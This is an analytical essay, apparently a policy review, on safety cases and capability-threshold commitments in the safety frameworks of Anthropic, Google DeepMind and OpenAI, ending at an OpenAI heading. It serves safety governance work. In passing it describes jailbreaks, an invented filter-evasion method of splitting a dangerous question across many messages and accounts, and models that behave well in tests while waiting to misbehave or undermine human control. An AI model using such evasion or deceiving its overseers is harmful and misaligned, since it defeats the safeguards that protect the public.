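# Safety Cases for Capability-Threshold Commitments in Frontier AI

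## Capability thresholds, safeguards and safety cases

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a small number of companies build them. Since 2023, many of these companies have published policies, usually called safety frameworks, on the gravest harms their models might cause: help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, and models that act outside human control. Most frameworks depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the developer says a model needs more safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as filters on its answers, limits on who may use it, monitoring, and security for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

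A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The practice is borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Researchers and some AI companies have proposed tying safety cases to capability thresholds, so that a developer whose model reaches a threshold would have to argue that its safeguards are sufficient.

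### If-then commitments

The core promise of most frameworks is conditional. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if they are not ready, the developer delays release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set it out in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in 2024.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to use one. A model that could act as an expert adviser, answering questions at each step and diagnosing mistakes from a photograph, would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model. Karnofsky therefore sets the threshold at the point where a model could give a malicious novice a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically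 damaging weapon. The novice has a college education but no deep knowledge of the field, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

The "then" part of the commitment has two requirements because there are two ways to get the advice from the model. Users can "jailbreak" it by finding patterns of dialogue that get it to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Anyone who obtains the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer may therefore release the model only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer who cannot do both should neither release nor keep the model. In practice, that probably means pausing development when tests show that the model is nearing the threshold.

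Nobody can run the ideal test, which would be to give novices a model and see whether they produce a weapon. Developers mostly use easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to give good advice on building a weapon, but doing well doesn't show that a model can. Some developers therefore leave a buffer by acting when a model seems close to the threshold.

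Part of the commitment's appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models soon can support it because it would bring in safeguards soon, and so can people who doubt that such models will ever arrive, since it requires little beyond testing if they are right. In 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models probably lacked the weapons capability, but the question has since become practical. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a very similar threshold, for models that significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds". Alongside the threshold, it lists protections that Anthropic already has and commits to maintaining, including classifiers (smaller models that screen for dangerous exchanges), access controls and bounties for people who report jailbreaks.

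Anthropic published the first version of that policy in September 2023, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the concept earlier that year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted a common set of voluntary commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each undertook to publish a framework and set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They would proceed with a model only if they assessed that the remaining risk would stay below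 those thresholds, and in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy it at all.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), though not all of these are full if-then commitments. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting a planned release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. METR's separate list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not yet published anything, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The published frameworks focus on mostly the same dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously), but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that they differ in how they define thresholds, how often developers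 test, and how far the promised response goes. Depending on the framework, the strongest response ranges from a pause to deleting a model's weights.

### Inherent, residual and marginal risk

The "remaining risk" in the Seoul text is what safety engineers call residual risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that they measure risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, first without safeguards (inherent risk) and then with safeguards counted (residual risk). A capability threshold is a rough stand-in for either measure, because it describes what a model can do but omits much of what determines actual harm, such as how many people are trying to cause it and what other obstacles they face.

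AI developers also increasingly use marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline, such as the risk that other developers' models already pose. Suppose that a model released without safeguards would lead to one successful attack every hundred years, and that safeguards stop nine attacks in ten. The inherent risk is one attack per hundred years, and the residual risk is one per thousand years. Now suppose that a rival already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. Most attackers will use the rival's model, so releasing the safeguarded one hardly changes the expected number of attacks. Its marginal risk against that baseline is close to zero, even though the model itself is the same.

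This reasoning matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), releasing such a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. That seems right for any single release, but risk can build up over many releases. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers pick different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' current ones, and that when the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise without being visible in any one comparison.

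### What a safety case contains

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators and engineers formally introduced the safety case in the nuclear industry in 1965, and car makers, health services and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted it. Most AI researchers use the version in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which adapts a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the conditions in which it will operate. The developer has to overturn the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the argument has to end in a claim about outcomes. "We ran the best available tests" is not enough, because it describes a process and could be true of a dangerous system.

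Every safety case has a top claim, a setting in which the claim holds, sub-claims that together establish it, evidence for each sub-claim, and reasoning that joins them. A miniature one for the weapons example might go like this:

1. Top claim: releasing this model will not make people with basic training significantly more likely to carry out a biological attack.
2. Setting: for the next year, customers use the model through the company's website, and the weights stay on the company's own servers.
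3. Sub-claims: (a) users cannot get useful weapons advice past the filters; (b) terrorists cannot steal the weights.
4. Evidence: for (a), a team of specialists spent 500 hours trying to break the filters and failed; for (b), an outside firm attacked the servers and failed.
5. Reasoning: an attacker can get the model's help only by asking for it through the website or by running a stolen copy, so if both routes are closed the model gives no help.

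According to Buhl and colleagues, a reviewer of such a case must check whether the sub-claims, if true, imply the top claim, and whether the evidence supports the sub-claims. The miniature can be challenged on both counts. According to line 5, there are only two routes, but a company may exempt some trusted customers from its filters, as Anthropic does, and an attacker could pose as one of them. The developer would need a third sub-claim about how it vets those customers. The evidence for line 4 may also be too weak, because the specialists stopped after 500 hours, while the public will keep trying for a year.

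AI safety cases sometimes leave out the reasoning that connects evidence to claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published sketch for citing evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. Reviewers can dispute such reasoning only if it is written down, as it is in line 5 of the miniature.

The deployment setting matters as much. If the company in the example published its weights, sub-claim (b) would have no meaning and sub-claim (a) would not help, since anyone could run the model without the filters. The developer would have to start the case again. Smaller changes, such as new jailbreaks or better tools that make an old model more capable, can also weaken a safety case, so Buhl and colleagues want developers to say in advance which changes would call for a new one. Feakins and colleagues go further and object that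 AI researchers mostly treat the safety case as something to write just before release. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system, so the need to make the argument shapes what they build.

### Four kinds of argument

The sub-claims depend on why the developer thinks the system is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible reasons into four kinds, and its names for them are now commonly used in the field.

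In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it. The developer works out what an attacker or the model itself would have to do to cause one, designs test tasks that are necessary steps in doing so, and shows that the model fails them even after training meant to help it succeed.

In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the model might be capable of serious harm and claims that measures around it prevent the harm. The miniature above is a control argument. The developer assumes that some users, and perhaps the model too, will try the best strategy they have, and must show that it fails.

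In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer claims that the model could cause serious harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. This is hard to establish from tests, because the model will meet situations in use that no tester thought of, and it might have behaved well in the tests only because it was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

*Deference* to trusted AI advisers applies when AI systems are too complex for people to judge. The developer relies on other AI systems' judgment that the model is safe. It must first show that these advisers judge at least as well as human decision-makers and give their honest judgment, so deference requires a prior trustworthiness argument about the advisers.

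Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four kinds of argument in roughly this order as models improve. Inability is the easiest to show and the first to stop working, since a more capable model will eventually pass the test tasks. A developer can also combine them, arguing inability for one kind of harm and control for another. But the later kinds were weakly supported when both papers appeared in 2024. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three. Buhl and colleagues judged that only inability arguments had reasonably established methods behind them.

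### The argument that frameworks leave unstated

A framework covers everything a company builds, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues nevertheless see an argument implicit in the existing frameworks. For a model below every threshold, the argument is roughly that such a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that the company's tests would show if a model had reached a threshold, and that they show this one has not, so the company may release it. For a model above a threshold, the argument is that the company has installed the safeguards its framework prescribes at that level, so the residual risk is acceptable.

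Each version has a premise that the company cannot establish by following its own framework. For a model below the thresholds, the premise is that the company set them in the right place, and for a model above a threshold, it is that the prescribed safeguards are good enough. Buhl and colleagues conclude that to make a safety case, a developer must show that it followed its framework and also explain why following it avoids unacceptable risk.

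An if-then commitment does not by itself require a company to explain why its safeguards are sufficient. If the commitment names particular measures, such as a filter and a bounty for jailbreaks, the company can keep its word by installing them, whether or not they work. If it names a result, as Karnofsky's does in asking that a determined user reliably fail, nobody can tell whether the company has kept its word without some account of why its measures achieve that result. Karnofsky's primer lists how to determine whether safeguards are sufficient among the "huge open questions" about the approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the frameworks of twelve developers and gave them a median score of about 18 percent, found many of the commitments too vague for a reader to assess whether the planned responses would be adequate. At Seoul, the companies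 promised to proceed only if they themselves assessed the residual risk as low enough, so everyone else still needs a reason to believe that the safeguards are sufficient.

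## What an argument adds to a list of safeguards

A framework supplies part of that reason. Written out as a chain, the reasoning for releasing a model above a threshold goes like this:

1. A model that reaches the threshold poses an unacceptable risk if it has no safeguards.
2. This model has reached the threshold.
3. The company has applied the safeguards on its list.
4. Those safeguards bring the risk from this model down to an acceptable level.
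5. So the company may release the model.

The company asserts step 1 when it sets the threshold, and its tests support step 2. Anyone with enough access can check step 3. A list of safeguards leaves out the premise in step 4, which the safety case has to supply.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without safeguards would create a 1 in 50 chance of a biological attack each year, and that the company considers 1 in 1,000 acceptable. A filter that cuts the chance by 90 percent leaves 1 in 500, which is twice the limit. A monitoring team that catches 80 percent of what gets past the filter would reduce it to 1 in 2,500. But an attacker who can disguise a question from the filter may also be able to disguise it from the monitors. If the monitors miss everything the filter misses, the risk stays at 1 in 500. A list of the two safeguards would be the same in both cases, so it can't show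 whether the risk is within the limit.

A sensible list of safeguards rests on some argument, since somebody chose those safeguards for a reason. But they chose them before the model was built, so the company still has to show that the reason holds for the model it is about to release.

A similar dispute arose in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assuring safety used to mean following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because Buhl and colleagues, who recount it, also report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

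### One threshold, three commitments

Take an invented threshold. A model reaches it if four people with biology degrees could use it to make a virus capable of starting a pandemic, and could not do so with textbooks and the internet alone. A company could write the "then" part of its commitment in at least three ways:

- Named controls: "We will screen every message with a filter, pay outsiders who report jailbreaks, check the identity of customers we exempt from the filter, and require two employees to approve any access to the weights."
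- Required outcome: "We will make sure that no such group gets significant help from the model."
- Required argument: "Before release, we will publish an argument, with evidence, that the model does not make such a group significantly more likely to succeed. If we learn that a premise is false, we will restrict the model until we have repaired the argument."

A company that promised specific controls complies by running them. If it promised an outcome, it complies only while that outcome holds, whether or not anyone can tell. If it promised an argument, the argument has to be good enough, so someone has to decide what standard it must meet.

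How outsiders can detect a breach depends on whether the company promised named controls, an outcome or an argument. They can check some named controls directly, by sending a message that the filter should block or looking for the bounty programme, but they cannot see whether two employees approve each use of the weights. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), it often remains unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. An outsider can prove a breach of a promised outcome by getting real weapons advice out of the model, but a failed attempt proves very little. If the company promised an argument, a missing document is obvious, and a competent reader can spot a gap in the reasoning without breaking the filter. However, the company must publish enough of the argument for the reader to assess, and it can always reply that the gap is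 unimportant.

Now suppose attackers learn to split a dangerous question into fifty harmless-looking ones and send them from ten accounts, while the filter examines each message on its own. The company that committed to named controls is still in full compliance, and its commitment gives it no reason to respond. The company that promised an outcome may have been in breach since the first group tried this method, perhaps without anyone noticing. The published argument should include the premise that an attacker has to put the dangerous question into some message that the filter sees. Splitting the question makes that premise false, and the company that published the argument can trace which of its conclusions depended on it.

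Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, give an example of this use in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* Someone posts a jailbreak on social media, and the company's response team goes back to the safety case written at release to judge whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient. Buhl and colleagues also concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. A safety case that a company promises today will therefore fall short of a proof.

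### Pistillo's proposal

The last of the three commitments ties the argument to a consequence. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) does the same for whole frameworks. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote the proposal in response to critics who had found the frameworks vague, narrow and hard to verify from outside.

Pistillo would rewrite both halves of the if-then commitment. On the "if" side, a standard list of "precursory capabilities" would replace each company's loosely worded thresholds. These are the smaller skills a model needs before it can do the dangerous thing, so they would also give earlier warning. Because an international standard usually takes about three years, AI companies could agree on a first version through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, and leave standards bodies to refine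 it.

The "then" part would commit the company to writing a safety case for every new system at set milestones. Pistillo doesn't settle the full list of milestones but suggests at least three: before further development, before internal use, and before release. If people used the system after release in a setting the case had not covered, the company would have to show that the case still held.

The company would also commit to acting on the case, according to how robust it was and how much confidence it justified. In the strict version, the company would not develop or deploy the system further until a case showed that the system was safe. If tests found one of the listed skills and the company could not make a solid inability or control argument, it would pause. Pistillo's draft clause for this situation commits the company to containment measures set out in advance if a system is "plausibly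 capable" of a listed skill and the company cannot yet demonstrate its safety.

Finally, the company would keep revising the framework based on its safety cases. In the invented example, the company might realise while writing the case that its testers had only tried single conversations, so nobody could be confident about attacks spread over several accounts. It would hold back the release until it could track requests across accounts. It would then add this tracking to its framework, so that every later model above the threshold had it from the start. In Pistillo's own example, a case might show that the security Anthropic prescribed for models able to do AI research autonomously was no longer enough as capabilities grew. Revising frameworks this way would give them the clear mechanism for regular updates that critics had said they lacked.

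Pistillo considers two opposite objections. The first is that safety cases might work so well that frameworks become unnecessary. Pistillo replies that a safety case concerns an existing system, while a framework commits a company in advance to what it will do about systems that don't exist yet. The second objection is that safety cases might not work at all. Pistillo cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that companies have less than a 20 percent chance of managing to make high-assurance safety cases, and are unlikely to pause if they can't. A company bound by the strict version would then be unable to proceed without breaking its word. Pistillo agrees that current cases are "best-guess" documents and that nobody can reliably quantify their confidence. Pistillo suggests waiting until companies have published their first cases, then phasing in the commitment to act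 over a longer period than the other two.

That answer gives up a lot. Writing cases and updating the framework are useful, but only the commitment to act stops a company from writing a weak case and releasing the model anyway. That commitment also depends most on a measure of confidence that does not exist. Until someone specifies which safeguards each level of confidence requires, a company following Pistillo's scheme would have to decide for itself, model by model.

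### Why Anthropic stopped listing controls for future thresholds

Anthropic gives a different reason for preferring arguments. Earlier versions of its policy listed required controls for each "AI Safety Level". In Appendix B of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that it still uses these levels to describe its current protections, but has found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future levels of capability. It prefers to set out what sort of argument a developer should make about the risk, and "what sorts of actors it should address". Elsewhere in the policy, it admits that it cannot yet give much detail about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which measures will make such a model safe.

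A company can make its demand for an argument quite specific without naming any controls, by stating which actors the argument must cover. For models that help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic wants the argument to cover individuals and relatively small teams. For models that could stand in for world-leading specialists in designing new weapons, it has to cover well-resourced teams too. For models that could automate AI research, it has to cover teams backed by the most capable states, and also the developer's own staff, including the chief executive. The argument gets harder to make at each step because the actors are stronger, but the developer is still free to choose its defences. Anthropic also lists what each argument "will likely require", such as restrictions on the model's behaviour that are hard to get around, but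 it presents these as expectations.

The reasoning is sound up to a point, because a list is only as good as its author's knowledge of the model and its attackers, and that knowledge is poor for models several generations away. But "overly rigid" is an odd description of what Anthropic gave up, which for the most dangerous future models was mostly a promise to write a list later. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewritten policy in February, it said that it had defined the early levels in significant detail and intentionally left the later ones "largely undefined". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, likewise observe that the standards for the next level up were never clearly defined.

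The same announcement contains some evidence in favour of definite requirements. Anthropic says its policy led it to build more accurate classifiers, because it needed them to meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons. This supports a firm target more than an itemised list, since Anthropic had already rewritten that standard in 2024 to specify what the safeguards should achieve and to drop much of the detail about how. It's still a reason to worry about a requirement so open-ended that a company can't tell whether it is falling short.

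As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections whatever its competitors do, while the "strong argument" is a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation for the weapons that people with basic training could make, but does not guarantee it.

### How far a company can stretch an argument

A company that writes its own argument has a lot of freedom in how it responds to a bad test result. Suppose that in the invented example, the specialists testing the filter find a jailbreak after 300 hours. If the company had promised a filter that survives 500 hours of expert attack, it would have failed, and anyone who saw the test log could tell. If it had promised an argument, it could still claim that four biology graduates would never find the jailbreak, or that the answers the testers got left out a crucial step.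 Either might be true. An honest correction and an excuse can look the same, and the people deciding which one it is know that the release date depends on their answer.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge much of this when they compare safety cases with specific rules as tools for a regulator. Rules are usually public, clear-cut and short enough for third parties to scrutinise, and a regulator can enforce them consistently. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and because reviewing it involves judgment, an inadequate case will sometimes pass. Feakins and colleagues describe what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believed. They see the same worry in Greenblatt's criticism that writing safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on collecting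 evidence. They reply that a properly made safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is a good answer about how engineers should work, but it offers little protection against a company that doesn't want to know how risky its system is.

Outside reviewers have now examined one real safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was safe because it lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue aims of its own while hiding them from its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports "important gaps and shortcomings" when the case was held to the rigour that a deployment decision demands. The reviewers attributed these more to the state of the field than to the company, so they aren't evidence that Google DeepMind exaggerated. The review does show that a capable developer can produce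 a case with gaps and that outsiders can find them.

A company can also interpret a list of safeguards loosely, usually when deciding whether the list applies. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated it as the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its framework, though it had no definitive evidence that the model did. Within about a week, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of skipping safeguards that the framework required at that level, which were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that this one could not. OpenAI called the framework's wording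 "ambiguous" and said that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence and relied on substitute tests.

The dispute supports both sides. The written requirement allowed an outside group to make a precise accusation within days, which would have been much harder if OpenAI had promised only to make a good argument. But the requirement didn't settle the dispute, because OpenAI could argue that its own condition had not been met, using evidence it admitted was indirect. In effect, the company made a short inability argument and published its reading of the rule in the report released with the model. If its framework had required a full argument beforehand, critics could have challenged the substitute tests before the release.

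A clear trigger can also affect what a developer does. In July 2026, critics quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to meet the framework's highest level for cybersecurity, "Critical", which requires safeguards to be in place before development continues. The following month, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached that level, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work until it could put stronger security controls in place. The if-then commitment worked roughly as intended, but the pause alone does not show whether the stronger controls were sufficient, which is the question in step 4.

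### Named controls as a minimum

The obvious response to the problem of stretching is to require both named controls and an argument. The controls would be a minimum that the company has to meet whatever it argues, and the argument would have to show that this minimum, plus anything the company adds, is sufficient. In the invented example, the company could not drop the filter or the bounty programme by arguing that it didn't need them. Outsiders could check the minimum item by item, and the listed protections would still be there even if the argument turned out to be worthless.

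This combination fits the advice that Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give to governments in *From Principles to Rules*. Specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they go out of date more easily and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, writing rules where people already know enough, and adding more rules over time, provided that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. A voluntary framework often lacks that oversight, which seems a reason to make the minimum more demanding than they suggest.

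A required minimum set of safeguards still becomes outdated. Once attackers have learned to split their questions across accounts, a filter that reads one message at a time is less effective, but the company has to keep paying for it. The usual solution is to allow substitutes. Anthropic reserves the right to change the specifics of its current protections as long as the replacements are equally or more robust. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, also anticipates that companies may demonstrate "equal or superior" results by other means. To make a substitution, a company has to argue only that one filter is at least as good as another, which is much easier to test than a claim about the total risk of a biological attack.

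Clymer and colleagues went further and suggested developing safety case arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases exist because fixed standards fit particular systems badly, and that turning an argument into a standard would remove the flexibility that justified using it. This objection is convincing if the standard would replace the argument, but much weaker if the standard only sets a minimum and a safety case is still required on top of it.

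The minimum does not, however, stop a company from stretching the part of its argument that goes beyond it. To prevent that, the company would have to state in advance which findings would defeat its case. For example, it might commit to withdraw the case if any tester with a biology degree gets a complete answer to one of twenty sealed questions within 500 hours. The company could still choose its safeguards and explain them however it liked, but it could no longer decide after a jailbreak at hour 300 that the jailbreak didn't count.

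## How company frameworks and laws ask for the argument

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Of current company documents, it comes closest to promising to name the findings that would defeat a safety case. In it, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This is weaker than naming the findings, because OpenAI can describe the conditions as loosely as it likes.

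The voluntary frameworks use other words for the argument, and companies have changed those words often. The changes affect what a company has to show, when it has to show it, and whether anyone outside the company will read the result.

### Anthropic

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first relied on lists of required controls. It also set a three-month interval between rounds of tests, 1 percent of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities, and a sixfold safety buffer. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer and had no technique that could confidently predict such a buffer. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal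 and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

Anthropic's experience shows how a company's difficulty in following a rule can become its reason for replacing the rule with a looser one. Anthropic disclosed its lapses itself, and nobody knew how to meet the buffer requirement reliably, so it seems a little harsh to say, as a sceptic could, that the company missed its targets and then removed them.

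The October 2024 version changed much of the policy from lists to arguments. Anthropic stopped naming the decisive tests in advance, because tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it would make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold. This requires the developer to show that the risk is acceptable, so a lack of proof of danger is not enough. Anthropic would present its findings about a model's abilities in a Capability Report and describe the protections in a Safeguards Report. It described the new process as "inspired by safety case methodologies".

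By May 2025, Anthropic required itself to make a "compelling case" before concluding that a model was below a threshold. The case had to show that the company had mapped the most likely and most damaging routes to harm and had not overlooked any route carrying substantial risk. If Anthropic could not show that the model was below the threshold, it would treat the model as above it.

In the Safeguards Report, Anthropic had to argue that it had met the standard for the threshold. For public release, that standard had seven criteria, some of which concerned results. For instance, testing had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. Anthropic also had to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. That is at least half of what a company must do to specify what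 would defeat its case. The standard for protecting the weights was closer to a checklist and included an expectation that roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security.

Even a very good report of this kind leaves open whether the standard is high enough. For one threshold, the policy went further and required an argument about the risk itself. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to make an affirmative case about misalignment (a model having aims or habits its developer did not intend). The case had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company had reduced them "to acceptable levels", with evidence about the model's abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it. Anthropic probably required this argument here because nobody could write a convincing list of controls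 for a misaligned model.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than the previous one. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the clause.

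The new policy has a table of four thresholds, and for each one "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" about the risk. Two thresholds concern weapons and one concerns automated research. The fourth concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, where people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets. For this threshold, the developer should argue that its systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. All four arguments end in claims about what will happen in the world. As described in the policy, they are much closer to a safety case than the 2025 Safeguards Report was.

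Anthropic's commitment to make these arguments is weaker, however. The table is a set of recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following. A separate column gives its own plans, and these differ from row to row:

- For misaligned systems, as for weapons that people with basic training could make, Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation but gives no guarantee.
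- For new kinds of weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses. It doesn't say whether it expects these to meet the recommendation, which calls for a higher standard, probably including security one step below the top of a five-level scale by the research institute RAND.
- For automated research, it "broadly" expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but makes no guarantee about how safe such advanced AI will be.

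Anthropic commits to requiring a strong argument for its most capable models only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

Anthropic commits more firmly to publishing a Risk Report, a public assessment of the overall risk from its models, every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether its models have crossed any of the thresholds, explain whether the benefits justify the risks and, where relevant, say whether it believes it is meeting the recommended standard. It could keep this commitment by publishing a careful explanation of why it falls short of that standard. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic therefore replaced a firm promise to make fairly narrow arguments with a recommendation to make much broader ones and a promise to report on how it is doing.

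The later versions mostly adjusted definitions, which matter because a recommendation tied to a threshold applies only once a model reaches it. Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold twice within five months. In April it clarified that the threshold meant a doubling of overall AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The weapons thresholds had also narrowed. The 2025 policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the 2026 table covers only chemical and biological ones, so no "strong argument" is due on radiological or nuclear weapons.

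### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It introduced the safety case in the second version of its framework, announced in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025). Under that version, when a model reached a critical level for misuse, the company would develop safeguards and a safety case, which it defined as "an assessable argument" that it had reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. The company would make the model generally available only after an internal governance body had reviewed and approved the case.

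Reviewing safety cases only before external release left out harm that a model might cause earlier, inside the company. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, extended the reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that such models could take undirected actions and that the company was likely to build them into its own development work.

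Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the assessment of safeguards "takes the form of a safety case". The company deploys a model only after the governance body finds the case adequate for each critical level the model has reached.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, made a residual risk assessment the main document. For models at a critical level, a "supplemental safety case" informs that assessment. The governance body decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, "including a safety case where a CCL has been reached". It's hard to tell from that phrase whether the body must find the safety case itself adequate, as it had to in 2025, or only take it into account.

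The practical difference may be small. Both versions list much the same considerations, such as how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will deploy the model and what rival models can do. A governance body that received a poor safety case would presumably hesitate to call the risk acceptable. But under the 2026 version, the company could argue that other parts of the assessment make up for a weak case, which in 2025 was enough to block a deployment.

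The 2026 text also changes the internal deployments it covers from "large scale" ones to "high-risk" ones, such as using a model to automate AI research or build internal security systems. This is probably an improvement, since a small deployment can be dangerous, but the company now has to classify each use. The 2025 text expressed the belief that the process would "reliably prevent" deployment of models with unacceptable risk, and the 2026 text drops the word "reliably".

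Version 3.1 also added two Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches one gets a residual risk assessment but no safety case. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the tracked and critical levels both concern helping people with low to medium resources, and they differ mainly in whether the resulting harm would be "significant" or "severe". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new levels but objects that the framework never explains this distinction. The objection matters because the distinction determines whether the company has to write a safety case.

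The other tracked level covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the models significantly undermining human control. In 2025, the company used nearly the same description for a critical level, but it marked that level as illustrative and attached no rules for accepting the risk. It now promises periodic assessments, which is progress, but it still does not require a safety case at this level. The 2025 text also had a higher level for models that might undermine human control undetected even while people monitored their outputs. The 2026 text has no equivalent, so such a model would need a safety case only if it also reached a critical level for something else, such as accelerating AI research.

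The requirement has two more limits. For misuse, it applies only to deployment outside the company, so Google DeepMind can use a model internally or keep developing it without a safety case. The safety case also covers only deployment safeguards. To protect the weights from theft, the framework recommends a security level for each threshold and lets the company use a different level if it judges that adequate. In the earlier miniature example, the company would have to argue that users cannot get past the filters, but could support the claim about theft by citing a standard.

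### OpenAI

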